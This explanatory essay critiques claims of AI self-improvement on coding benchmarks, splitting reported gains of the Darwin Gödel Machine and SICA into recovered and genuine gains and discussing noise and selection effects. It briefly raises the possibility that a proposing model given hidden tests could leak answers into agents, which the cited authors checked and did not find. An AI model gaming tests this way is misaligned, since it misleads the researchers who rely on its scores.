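# Weak starting agents and outdated baselines in claims of AI self-improvement

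## What an improvement score is compared with

A self-improving AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that edits its own code, instructions or tools and keeps the edits that improve its performance on a set of test tasks. Much of the research is on coding agents, because an agent that is good at changing code can use that skill to change its own. The usual evidence of improvement is the agent's scores before and after the self-improvement run. For example, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported a coding agent that went from solving 20% of the tasks in a well-known benchmark to 50%.

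The 30-point improvement depends as much on the starting agent, which the researchers chose, as on the final agent's score of 50%. If they had started with an agent that scored 10% and the final agent had still scored 50%, the improvement would have been 40 points, but the final agent would have been no better.

### Agents, scaffolds and the loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so to fix a bug it needs software that writes its prompts, extracts commands from its replies, runs them, and puts the results into the next prompt. Anthropic calls this software the scaffolding (another term is "harness") and uses "agent" for the model and its scaffolding together. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) and Σ is the scaffold. The scaffold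 consists of prompts, memory, tools, and control logic such as routing and scheduling.

A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier relative of the benchmark described below, GPT-4 scored 2.7% in an early scaffold and 28.3% in a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). People writing better scaffolds raised the score by almost 26 points without changing the model. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites later examples, with Claude 3.7 rising from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold and GPT-4o scoring 23% in one public scaffold and 33.2% in another. So a rise of 30 points from rewriting a scaffold is large but not unheard of, and a poor enough starting scaffold leaves room for it.

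The *Darwin Gödel Machine* keeps the model frozen and changes only the scaffold. Each round starts with an agent from an archive of earlier agents. That agent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts and proposes one new feature, such as a tool that edits single lines where the old tool could only overwrite whole files. It then receives the proposal as an ordinary programming task and implements it in its own code. The system runs the resulting agent on benchmark tasks. If the new agent still works and can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it scored lower than its parent, and it may become a parent in a later round.

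Other systems are stricter. In the general scheme that Ren and colleagues describe, a checking step, such as a test suite, accepts the edit or restores the agent's previous version. Ren and colleagues also require the change to last. By their definition, an agent that retries within one task but keeps nothing afterward is not self-improving, so they class SWE-agent and Agentless, two coding agents that people designed by hand, as non-self-improving baselines. A baseline is whatever researchers compare a new result with.

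### Two coding benchmarks

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic grading. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, each from a real issue (a bug report or request) on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the issue was fixed. After the agent edits the code, the grader runs two sets of tests that the agent never sees. One set failed on the old code and should now pass, while the other passed before and has to keep passing.

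All 500 tasks come from 12 Python projects, and nearly half come from the web framework Django. Brand and Denain estimate that about 90% of the tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour.

OpenAI, which had released SWE-bench Verified together with the makers of the original SWE-bench, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the human-written fixes or task details from memory. OpenAI's reviewers also found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 hard tasks. That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the whole set, well above the 5 to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated the year before. Memorisation probably distorts a before-and-after comparison less than it distorts a ranking of models, because both agents use the same model,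 though a better scaffold might also get more out of what the model remembers. The faulty tasks mostly limit how high an agent can score.

Polyglot consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from Exercism, a site that teaches programming, in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust. Most of the work is writing a solution in one file, whereas SWE-bench Verified involves making a repair inside a large project. In the standard procedure, described in Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*, a model that fails an exercise gets the test errors and a second attempt, and the headline score counts both attempts. Zhang and colleagues counted only the first attempt (pass@1), so their Polyglot scores aren't comparable with those on the public leaderboard.

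### Three comparisons

The headline result compares the final agent with the starting agent. This can show that the agent improved during the run, but not that the final agent is good or that self-modification caused the improvement, since a person might have added the same missing tools in an afternoon.

Papers on self-improving agents often include an ablation, which is a version of the method with one part removed. In one ablation by Zhang and colleagues, the original starting agent makes all the edits, so the editor never gets better at editing. If the full method scores higher than this version, the removed part contributed to the improvement. But the full method and its ablations all begin from the same starting agent, and if that agent lacks something obvious, each of them can easily raise its score by adding it. The full method can beat every ablation by a wide margin and still score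 lower than an agent that was already publicly available.

The improved agent can also be compared with an outside agent that people designed and tuned by hand. This comparison can show whether the run produced something better than what already existed, but not which part of the method was responsible. For a fair comparison, a suitable outside agent is a reference agent, meaning a competent hand-designed agent that uses the same model on the same tasks.

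It is easy to compare scaffolds without holding the model constant, because public leaderboards rank whole systems. SWE-bench's main leaderboard mixes different agents running on different models. Its maintainers also run a separate comparison in which every model uses the same minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, so that differences in score come from the models. A claim about scaffold improvement instead needs a comparison of several scaffolds on one model. Even small changes to a scaffold can matter. The maintainers caution that results from version 1 of mini-SWE-agent are not necessarily comparable with those from version 2, which passes commands from the model in a different way.

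Measuring how well an agent improves itself requires its starting score as well as its final one. *Agent Plasticity* (2026), a paper on how to measure self-improvement, points out that an agent may finish high because it started strong. In its experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol started below Claude Opus 4.8 and finished above it, and a table of final scores alone would not have shown how much of that result came from learning. The reference is still needed to judge whether the product is any good.

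### Splitting the rise in two

With all three scores in hand, the rise splits by simple arithmetic:

final − start = (reference − start) + (final − reference)

The first term is the recovered gain, the part of the improvement that brings the starting agent up to the reference agent's level. The second is the gain beyond that level. Here are four invented cases, in percentage points.

| Case | Start | Reference | Final | Rise | Reference − start | Final − reference |
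|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 45 | 50 | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 25 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| D | 20 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 40 | −10 |

Cases A and B end with equally good agents, measured against the same reference. The rise in A is three times as large only because A started lower. A and C have the same headline result, a rise from 20% to 50%, but the final agent in C is far better than what people had built, while the one in A is slightly better.

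In case D the second term is negative. The reference agent scored 40 points above the starting agent and the run gained 30, so the final agent is still 10 points below the reference and all of the improvement is recovery. The result may still be interesting because the system closed three quarters of the gap to expert design without human help, but it isn't evidence that the system designs agents better than people do.

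The split depends on how strong the reference agent is. If researchers pick one that is 5 points weaker than it should be, 5 points move from the first term to the second, while the headline improvement stays the same. A neglected or outdated reference agent therefore makes a method look more inventive than it is. The obvious protection is to give the reference equal tuning, with the same number of tries, the same data for choosing settings, and the same rule for picking the winner.

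### How large a difference has to be

Every score in the split carries some luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar tasks. On that view the standard error of a pass rate, roughly how far the measured rate tends to fall from the rate on the whole pool, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks. It is largest when p is one half. The last column of the table gives the gap that two agents near 50% would need to pass the usual 5% significance test if all one had were their two overall scores. That is 1.96 × √2 times the standard error, because both scores are uncertain.

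| Tasks (n) | Standard error at p = 0.5 (points) | Gap needed between two agents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 | 19.6 |
| 60 | 6.5 | 17.9 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| 300 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 6.2 |

These figures assume that tasks are independent, which is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified because a large share of its tasks come from Django. When tasks come in related groups, the true uncertainty can be larger. Miller found it to be about three times larger on one reading-comprehension benchmark, where many questions share a passage. That factor can't be assumed to hold for coding tasks, but the finding suggests that the uncertainties in the table are lower bounds.

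If each agent in case A attempted the same 200 tasks, the 25-point gap between start and reference would be more than five standard errors, leaving no serious doubt that the difference is real. The 5-point gap between reference and final, which bears on whether the system outdid human designers, would be only one standard error, so 200 tasks could barely distinguish it from chance.

Comparing the agents task by task can reduce the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, because the difficulty of tasks that are hard for both agents cancels out. In case A, the reference agent solved 90 of the 200 tasks and the final agent solved 100. Suppose they disagree on only 30 tasks, with the final agent alone solving 20 and the reference agent alone solving 10. The standard error of the 5-point difference then falls from 5.0 points to 2.7. If they disagree on 90 tasks, split 50 to 40, it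 falls only to 4.7. The overall scores are the same in both situations, which is a good reason to publish results for each task.

Real comparisons tend to fall in between. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models and agents and offers a rule of thumb that, with one attempt per task, the standard error of the paired difference is about the same as the standard error of a single score. For 200 tasks that is 3.5 points, so the final agent's lead in case A could still be due to chance.

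More attempts per task would also help, because an agent's score varies between identical runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings (temperature controls how random the model's word choices are), ten times each, on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent's scores ranged from 28.8% to 32.4%, and setting the temperature to zero did not eliminate the variation.

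Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this part of the noise, but not the part that comes from which tasks are in the benchmark. Wang calculates the combined effect for HumanEval, an older set of 164 Python problems. Two models scoring near 50% must differ by 11 points to be told apart when only their overall scores are available, by 8 when the comparison is paired, and by 2 to 4 when it is paired and averaged.

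In a self-improvement run, researchers generate many agents and report the one with the highest score. That agent is usually a bit lucky as well as good, whereas the starting agent was not selected for its score. Running the winner again removes the effect of luck in the original attempts. Researchers also have to test it on tasks that were not used in the search to find out whether it merely suits the tasks used to select it.

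## The Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench: 20% to 50%

Sakana AI's public announcement of the system, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, reports that the SWE-bench score rose from 20.0% for the starting agent to 50.0% for the final agent. In October 2024, seven months before the paper came out, a simple hand-designed agent running on the same model had already scored 49%.

### How the search runs

The run begins with a single agent in the archive and lasts 80 iterations, each of which produces one new agent.

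The choice of parent is random, but it favours agents with high scores and agents with few offspring. An agent i with score αᵢ and nᵢ children that can still edit code gets the weight

wᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

and its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. The first factor is 0.50 for an agent that solves half of the tasks and only 0.05 for one that solves a fifth, so the starting agent soon becomes an unlikely parent, though never an impossible one. The second factor keeps one strong agent from taking every turn. Once the 50% agent has ten working children, its weight has dropped to about that of a childless agent at 20%.

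A second model, OpenAI's o1, proposes each change. It receives the parent's code and the record of one SWE-bench task that the parent failed, including the attempted fix and the hidden tests, and writes a GitHub issue describing one general improvement. The parent then resolves the issue in its own code, using its current editing tools. Zhang and colleagues used o1 because it reasoned better than the other models available to them at the time, and they see no obstacle in principle to letting the agent diagnose itself.

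Because o1 is given the hidden tests, its proposals could put the answers into the new agent. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and modifications by hand and found no sign of such cheating. The code changes they print are general and would apply to any project.

To save money, the system tests new agents in stages. It first gives each agent ten tasks to check whether it can still edit code, and discards the agents that can't. Of 80 new agents, 41 (51.3%) passed. Agents that pass get 50 more tasks, and the most promising get another 140, for a total of 200. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. The whole run took two weeks and cost about $22,000.

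The 200 tasks come from only three of the benchmark's 12 projects: 153 from Django, 25 from the documentation tool Sphinx and 22 from the astronomy library Astropy. The same tasks guided the search, so the 50.0% is not a score on held-out tasks. It is also the highest score among about 40 working agents, so it probably includes some luck, perhaps a few points.

### What the starting agent lacked

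The starting agent had two tools. One ran Bash commands (Bash is a standard command line). The other viewed, created and edited files, but only whole files, so the model had to load an entire file to look at one function and write the entire file out again to change one line. The tool's description stated this limitation. The model could avoid it by using Bash, which can also edit files, and the Bash tool's description suggested a command for printing a range of lines. Zhang and colleagues call this agent "intentionally lightweight to provide a simple starting point" from which they could demonstrate self-improvement clearly.

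Six modifications lead from this agent to the best one in the run:

1. If its fix is empty or changes only test files, the agent starts over, for up to three attempts.
2. The edit tool can display a range of lines.
3. The edit tool replaces one passage of text with another, where it used to overwrite the file.
4. When the conversation outgrows the model's input limit, the agent summarises the older part and carries on. The starting agent's code caught this error and then did nothing about it.
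5. The agent writes up to three candidate fixes, runs regression tests on each (tests of behaviour that should stay the same) and submits the one that does best.
6. When it writes a later candidate, the agent sees the earlier ones and their test results.

Two of the final agent's ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents but still had better descendants. This is the argument for keeping weaker agents in the archive.

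Someone who builds coding agents would recognise everything on this list. The third item closely matches the edit tool that Anthropic described in October 2024, which takes an `old_str` and a `new_str` and makes the replacement only if the old text occurs exactly once. The evolved tool has the same two argument names and the same rule. The design may have come from the training data of one of the models, or both tools may follow an older convention. For the fifth item, the starting agent's code already contained functions for scoring test reports and breaking ties between candidates, but its main routine made a single attempt and didn't use them.

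Even so, the run wasn't trivial, because no person told the system to add these features, and it had to combine them into an agent that still worked.

### Two hand-designed agents on the same model

Zhang and colleagues compared the evolved agent to OpenHands with CodeAct v2.1, the best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced by April 2025. OpenHands ran on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 53.0% on all 500 tasks. On the 200 tasks used in the search, it solved 102 (51.0%) and the evolved agent solved 100 (50.0%), so it is fair to call the results "comparable", as Zhang and colleagues do. The starting agent was 31 points behind OpenHands, and the run made up 30 of them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their agent falls short of the best closed-source ones.

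A much simpler scaffold had scored almost as high as OpenHands and similar agents. Matching one of them is therefore less impressive than it sounds when the Darwin Gödel Machine paper describes them as "painstakingly shaped by human efforts".

Anthropic published that scaffold for the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Like the starting agent, it consisted of a prompt, a Bash tool and an edit tool. The model worked until it decided it was finished or had filled its context of 200,000 tokens (word fragments). It solved 49% of the 500 tasks. Its Bash tool has the same description, word for word, as the starting agent's. *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), a blog post that compares the two hand-designed agents, reproduces Anthropic's description. The edit tools differ most. Anthropic's engineers had tried several ways of specifying an edit and found string replacement the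 most reliable.

With this scaffold as the reference agent, the rise splits as follows:

50 − 20 = (49 − 20) + (50 − 49) = 29 + 1

About 29 of the 30 points are recovered gain, and 1 point is gain beyond the reference.

These figures are approximate because Anthropic tested on all 500 tasks and Zhang and colleagues on 200. OpenHands scored 2 points lower on the 200 than on the 500. If Anthropic's scaffold did too, it would score 47%, so 27 points of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain would bring it level with that scaffold and 3 would put it ahead. On 200 tasks, neither this 3-point lead nor the 1-point lead without the adjustment is distinguishable from zero. The task-by-task results of both hand-designed agents are public, so anyone could count how many of the 200 tasks Anthropic's scaffold solved instead of estimating its score.

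Zhang and colleagues also set a strict time limit on every agent run, while some of Anthropic's runs went on for more than 100 turns. The strict limit could have lowered the scores of both the starting agent and the evolved one. If so, the evolved agent is somewhat better than the split suggests.

The number of attempts, however, favors the evolved agent. It can write three candidate fixes for a task and choose among them with the help of tests, whereas Anthropic's scaffold makes one continuous attempt. Equal tuning would give Anthropic's scaffold three candidates and the same selection method. It would then probably score above 49%, which could erase the evolved agent's 1-point lead.

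The prompts also differed. Anthropic's prompt advised the model to write a script that reproduced the error, fix the code, and run the script again. The starting agent's prompt gave the location of the code, the problem, and information about the project's tests. The comparison between the agents is still fair because the prompt is part of the scaffold, but we can't attribute all 29 points to string replacement.

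OpenHands is not really a second, independent reference. According to *OpenHands CodeAct v2.1 v/s Tools + Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, it reused Anthropic's prompt and edit tool code, and differed mainly in a short system message and the description of its Bash tool. So the evolved agent and both hand-designed agents near 50% all edit files by string replacement.

The same post compares the two hand-designed agents task by task. OpenHands solved 265 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic's scaffold solved 245. Both agents solved 205 of the same tasks, while OpenHands alone solved 60 and Anthropic's scaffold alone solved 40. From these counts, the standard error of their 4-point difference is about 2 points, so even OpenHands's lead over the simpler scaffold is only just significant.

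The OpenHands prompt also mistakenly still named a directory, `/repo`, that didn't exist in its setup, and in several of the logged runs the model searched for it. Correcting the prompt might have raised the reference score a little.

### The same comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Zhang and colleagues also ran the starting and evolved agents with other models, without repeating the search. On 200 tasks, the score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 19.0% for the starting agent to 59.5% for the evolved one. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. They conclude that the improvements are not tied to the model used in the search. The SWE-bench results support this, but an agent evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini gained only about 1 point with two Claude models. Selection also affected the 59.5% less than the original 50.0%, because nobody selected the agent for its score with Claude 3.7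 Sonnet, though the agent may still suit these 200 tasks in particular.

The rise of 40.5 points is larger than the original 30-point rise. Splitting it requires reference scores with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide several in *Lita*. To find out how simple a coding agent can be, they compared scaffolds of different complexity on the same models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, OpenHands scored 58.0% and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal public scaffold, scored 52.8%. Their own Lita scored 53.0%, and Lita-mini, a version with only a terminal, scored 48.6%.

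| Model | Reference agent | Start | Reference | Final | Reference − start | Final − reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's scaffold (500 tasks) | 20.0 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 29.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenHands (same 200 tasks) | 20.0 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 31.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Lita-mini | 19.0 | 48.6 | 59.5 | 29.6 | 10.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | mini-SWE-agent | 19.0 | 52.8 | 59.5 | 33.8 | 6.7 |
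| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | OpenHands | 19.0 | 58.0 | 59.5 | 39.0 | 1.5 |

The evolved agent leads mini-SWE-agent by 6.7 points, which would be a respectable gain, and OpenHands by 1.5 points. OpenHands is the better reference for a claim about matching expert design, because mini-SWE-agent is deliberately minimal, while the evolved agent uses three candidates and test runs. The evolved agent would be slightly behind the model provider's own figure, which Dai and colleagues list as 61.0%. These reference scores come from other researchers' test setups, not from the 200 tasks used in the search, so differences of a point or two mean little.

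The starting agent's 19.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the odd result in the table. This newer, stronger model did no better in that agent than the older one, although the same change of model raised the evolved agent's score from 50.0% to 59.5%. Even o3-mini scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the starting agent. The three models scored between 19% and 23% in the starting agent, but between 33% and 59.5% in the evolved one. Since changing the model hardly affected the starting agent's score, the scaffold was probably limiting its score.

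A shortage of tools can't explain the starting agent's low score. Lita-mini has no edit tool, and it scored 48.6% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The starting agent had both a terminal and an edit tool but scored almost 30 points less, so something in it seems to have hurt its performance.

The edit tool is an obvious possible cause. A model with a dedicated edit tool will tend to use it, even when that means rewriting a long file to change one line. Doing so uses many tokens, risks accidental changes elsewhere in the file, and brings the conversation closer to the input limit, which the starting agent had no way to handle reaching. But empty fixes, the time limit, or some incompatibility between the agent's code and the newer model could also explain the scores.

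Neither the paper nor the README of its code repository gives a cause. Zhang and colleagues published the models' output logs, so someone could count how many of the 162 tasks that the starting agent failed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended in an empty fix, a timeout, an overlong conversation or a plain wrong answer. Without that count, it is hard to know what the 40.5 points measure. A large part of them may come from removing a fault that competent agents didn't have.

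### What the ablations test

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the search needed its two distinctive parts, the self-improving editor and the archive, by running versions without one or the other. In one version, the starting agent makes all the edits, including those to later agents. In another, there is no archive, and each new agent descends from the latest one that can still edit code, even if its score has dropped. They also ran a greedy version that always chooses the best agent as the parent, imitating the Self-Improving Coding Agent, a similar system from the same period.

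| Version | Final score (%) | New agents that could still edit code (%) | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0 | 51.3 | about $22,000 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 32.5 | about $10,000 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 32.5 | about $10,000 |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7 | not reported | not reported |

The paper gives no number of runs for SWE-bench. It does report three runs of the full method on Polyglot, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and it refers to the SWE-bench experiment as a single run, so most of these scores probably come from one run each. (The 39.7% may be an average, since it doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 60 or 200.)

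When the starting agent made all the edits, the search still reached 39.0%, so 19 of the 30 points did not depend on the editor getting better at editing. The other 11 are the evidence for self-improvement in the stronger sense, where a better agent makes better changes. On 200 tasks, 11 points is about 2.2 standard errors, calculated from the two overall scores alone. That narrowly passes the usual significance test, but the test doesn't account for chance differences between searches. Another run might find its best features earlier or miss them.

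Comparing the full method only with the version that has no archive overstates the archive's value. That version can't go back after a bad modification, and it finished just 3 points above the starting agent and 27 below the full method. The greedy version is a more sensible alternative, and the full method beat it by 10.3 points.

The version with a fixed editor and the version with no archive also cost less than half as much as the full method. This is partly because the full method produced more working agents to test, and better agents generally cost more to run. But for the price of the full method, the version with a fixed editor could have run for roughly twice as many iterations. Zhang and colleagues report that this version's gains tapered off early, and they argue that a method that keeps improving is worth a higher price than one that stalls. The early plateau makes it less likely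 that more iterations would have closed the gap, but they didn't test this.

There are good reasons to start with a weak agent. It has so little in place that a reader can follow each of the six modifications and see what it added. All the versions also began from the same agent, so a low start can't by itself explain why one finished above another. Starting low also leaves room for differences to show. If the search had started from a 49% agent, even a method that worked might have gained only 5 points, which would be barely detectable with 200 tasks.

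This defence applies to the claim that, from this starting point, the full method searches better than its three ablations, but not to the comparison with human design. All three ablations finished at least 9 points below Anthropic's two-tool scaffold, so beating them is weak evidence that the method can improve an already competent agent.

The 11-point advantage of the self-improving editor may depend on the weak start. In that ablation, the fixed editor is the starting agent, which has to rewrite whole files, and about two thirds of the agents it produced could no longer edit code. The full method lost this handicap once its agents acquired string replacement. If the starting agent had already had string replacement, the fixed editor would have had a decent tool from the first iteration, and the advantage might have been much smaller, though it might have survived if later modifications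 also help with editing.

A run starting from a scaffold like Anthropic's, along with the same fixed-editor ablation, would address both questions. The two would cost about $32,000 at the reported prices, and more if the researchers used all 500 tasks to detect smaller differences.

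## The Self-Improving Coding Agent: 17% to 53% on 50 tasks

The greedy ablation of the Darwin Gödel Machine imitates the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). SICA's score on SWE-bench Verified rose even further, from 17% to 53%, and it ran mostly on the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its starting agent had many more parts than the Darwin Gödel Machine's but did about as badly.

### What the loop rewards

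In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), a system runs an agent on a set of benchmarks and stores the agent's code and results in an archive. The best agent so far then studies the archive, picks one improvement and writes it into the code, which can take about an hour. The system runs the new agent on the same benchmarks, and the loop repeats.

"Best" means highest utility. For each problem, this is

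U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, cost/$10)) + 0.25 × (1 − min(1, time/300 s))

The system cancels any attempt that reaches 300 seconds and halves its utility. Speed and low cost make up half of the utility formula, so an agent that gave up instantly at no cost would still score 0.5. The published averages put the starting agent's utility at about 0.59 before timeout penalties.

The scores come from four benchmarks: 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 50 competition-style problems from LiveCodeBench, and two homemade tests, one of editing files and one of finding where a project defines a given symbol. The loop optimized a utility that also depends on cost and the other three benchmarks, not just the SWE-bench score. If the four benchmarks count equally, the whole 36-point rise on SWE-bench adds only 0.045 to this utility. The agent that scored 53% has a utility of about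 0.66, while the next one, with 51%, has 0.68 because it was cheaper and did better on two of the other benchmarks.

### An elaborate agent that scored 17%

Robeyns and colleagues say they started with "a sophisticated coding agent". Its main agent has no tools for doing the task itself, so it has to delegate to sub-agents for coding, general problem solving and reasoning. The reasoning sub-agent runs on OpenAI's o3-mini. Another model, the overseer, monitors the run from a parallel thread and can message or cancel an agent that is stuck in a loop.

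Despite this machinery, the agent's only dedicated tool for changing a file overwrote the whole file. The project's README, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *self_improving_coding_agent* page, calls the agent "a minimal agent that can just about perform the meta-improvement task". That description fits its tools, which were poor, although the agent had a lot of software for organising work.

A scaffold is simple if it has few parts, and weak if it scores low compared with other scaffolds on the same model. Anthropic's two-tool scaffold was simple but not weak, since it scored 49% with the model that SICA used.

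The number of parts in a scaffold doesn't reliably show how strong it is. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffold design, lists GPT-4o at 23.2% in SWE-agent, where the model chooses each action, and at 38.8% in Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet does better in the more elaborate scaffold, scoring 63.2% in SWE-agent with extra tools and 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent. Some of these differences may come from unequal numbers of attempts. Still, readers can't tell whether a starting agent is weak just because a paper calls it "minimal" or "sophisticated".

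SICA's extra parts may even have hurt its performance, because they take time. The coding sub-agent has instructions to read the project's documentation, study its conventions, perhaps build a prototype, make the edit, test it end to end and clean up. It had less than five minutes for all this, because the main agent had already used some of the time.

Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the time limit may have lowered the starting scores, especially on SWE-bench. They add that much of the early improvement came from features that made editing faster and cheaper, which ordinary SWE-bench scores reflect less. Some of the 36-point gain therefore comes from speed. It is hard to tell how much, because the paper reports only the average time across all four benchmarks, which fell from 130 to 117 seconds. Running the starting agent on the same 50 tasks without the limit would show how much.

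### Sixteen agents, 50 tasks

The run produced 15 new agents. Here are some of them, with the change that each one introduced:

| Iteration | Change | SWE-bench Verified, 50 tasks (%) | LiveCodeBench, 50 problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | starting agent | 17 | 65 |
| 3 | edits files by specifying differences | 22 | 64 |
| 4 | simpler tests for an editing component | 38 | 54 |
| 9 | finds symbols by parsing the code | 47 | 61 |
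| 12 | combines parsing with text search | 44 | 64 |
| 13 | shows less context around each edit | 27 | 61 |
| 14 | parses only the relevant code | 53 | 67 |
| 15 | not listed | 51 | 71 |

From iteration 9 onward, the SWE-bench score stays between 44% and 53%, except for the fall to 27% at iteration 13. That fall probably had little effect on later agents, because the loop builds on the agent with the highest utility, and by my calculation from the published averages, that wasn't agent 13.

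The agent at iteration 4 scored 38%, while no earlier agent had scored above 22%. The edit made at that iteration simplified some tests to make the code easier to maintain, which probably doesn't explain the increase. Earlier changes may have begun to help, or the higher score may be due to chance.

Nine of the 16 SWE-bench scores are odd percentages, even though each of the 50 tasks is worth 2 percentage points. The paper doesn't explain this. Averaging two attempts per task or giving partial credit could produce odd percentages. The estimates below assume one attempt per task.

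A set of 50 tasks doesn't distinguish well between agents. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) uses another random set of 50 from SWE-bench Verified, and four of its entries tie at 54%. They include o4-mini at low reasoning effort, which cost $259 to run, and Claude Opus 4.1, which cost $1,790.

With so few tasks, the usual standard-error formula also tends to give error bars that are too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that, in simulations with 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for small samples. (Aitchison also co-wrote the SICA paper.) The Wilson interval is 9% to 30% for the starting agent's 17%, and 39% to 66% for the best agent's 53%. These intervals don't overlap, so there is little doubt that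 the agent improved on tasks like these, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

The 53% is also the highest of 16 scores. If all 16 agents had been equally good, the highest score would typically be about 12 points too high. They clearly weren't equally good, so the agents near the peak are a better guide. Apart from iteration 13, the agents from iteration 9 onward scored 47, 46, 44, 44, 53 and 51%, averaging 47.5% with a standard deviation of just under 4 points.

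One agent run six times could easily produce such a spread. When Bjarnason and colleagues repeated identical runs on all 500 tasks, the standard deviation was mostly between 1 and 1.8 points. On 50 tasks, the same randomness would give a standard deviation about three times as large, or 3 to 6 points. So about 5 points of the peak could be luck, and a fairer summary might be a rise from 17% to 48%. The starting score looks more reliable, since the first four agents average 17.5%.

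Rerunning the best agent on the same 50 tasks would not be enough, because it may be overfitted to them. Each round of editing starts by examining the problems on which earlier agents did best and worst. Running both the starting agent and the best agent on the other 450 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would test whether the improvement carries over to new tasks. This would cost about $1,900 at the paper's average cost per task, or $9,000 if every task reached the $10 cap. It would also reduce the standard error of the improvement from about 9 points to 3.

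Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this kind of inflation in a simpler setting, where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for classifying text and solving maths problems. When the loops used 64 tasks to choose among rewrites, the score on those tasks rose about 7 points more than the score on 600 held-out tasks. With 256 tasks, the difference was under 2 points. The 7-point figure doesn't carry over to SICA, which tried 15 changes where these loops tried up to 80, and also selected for cost, speed and other benchmarks.

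For loops with 16 selection tasks, Hu and Tang also tried correcting the bias by scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 fresh tasks. This removed the average bias, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points. Another 50 tasks would therefore be a useful check on SICA's rise, but measuring it well would take a few hundred.

Even then, the result would come from a single run. Robeyns and colleagues found that early ideas strongly influenced later ones, so a poor first idea could spoil a run. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), Ye, Li and colleagues repeated self-improvement runs with web-browsing agents that save lessons from earlier tasks. On one set of 48 tasks, three runs of the same method differed by up to 10.4 points, compared with 2.1 points for the agent without the saved lessons.

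### No outside agent on SWE-bench

Robeyns and colleagues compare SICA with no outside hand-designed agent on SWE-bench, although Anthropic's scaffold and OpenHands both had published scores with the same Claude model. With Anthropic's scaffold as the reference agent, SICA's rise splits like this:

53 − 17 = (49 − 17) + (53 − 49) = 32 + 4

A four-point difference on 50 tasks is only two tasks, far too few to show that SICA was better. OpenHands also scored 53%, so SICA shows no gain over it.

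This split may be unfair to SICA, because neither reference agent had to finish within five minutes. If Anthropic's scaffold solved only 35% under that limit, 18 points of SICA's gain would be catching up to that scaffold and 18 would be going beyond it, which would be much more impressive. But SICA also had an advantage over the reference agents, because only it could consult o3-mini. Running Anthropic's scaffold on the same 50 tasks, with the same time limit and access to o3-mini, would resolve most of the uncertainty about the split.

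We also don't know how much SICA would gain from a better starting agent. Ye and colleagues tested this for ReasoningBank, one of the methods for saving lessons. Its developers had reported a rise from 46.7% to 53.9% on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena. Ye and colleagues used a newer model and a better scaffold, which scored 54.8% without any saved lessons. Adding ReasoningBank raised the score by 1.5 points, which was not statistically significant. SICA's gain might shrink less, since web browsing is a different task from coding and ReasoningBank doesn't change the agent's code.

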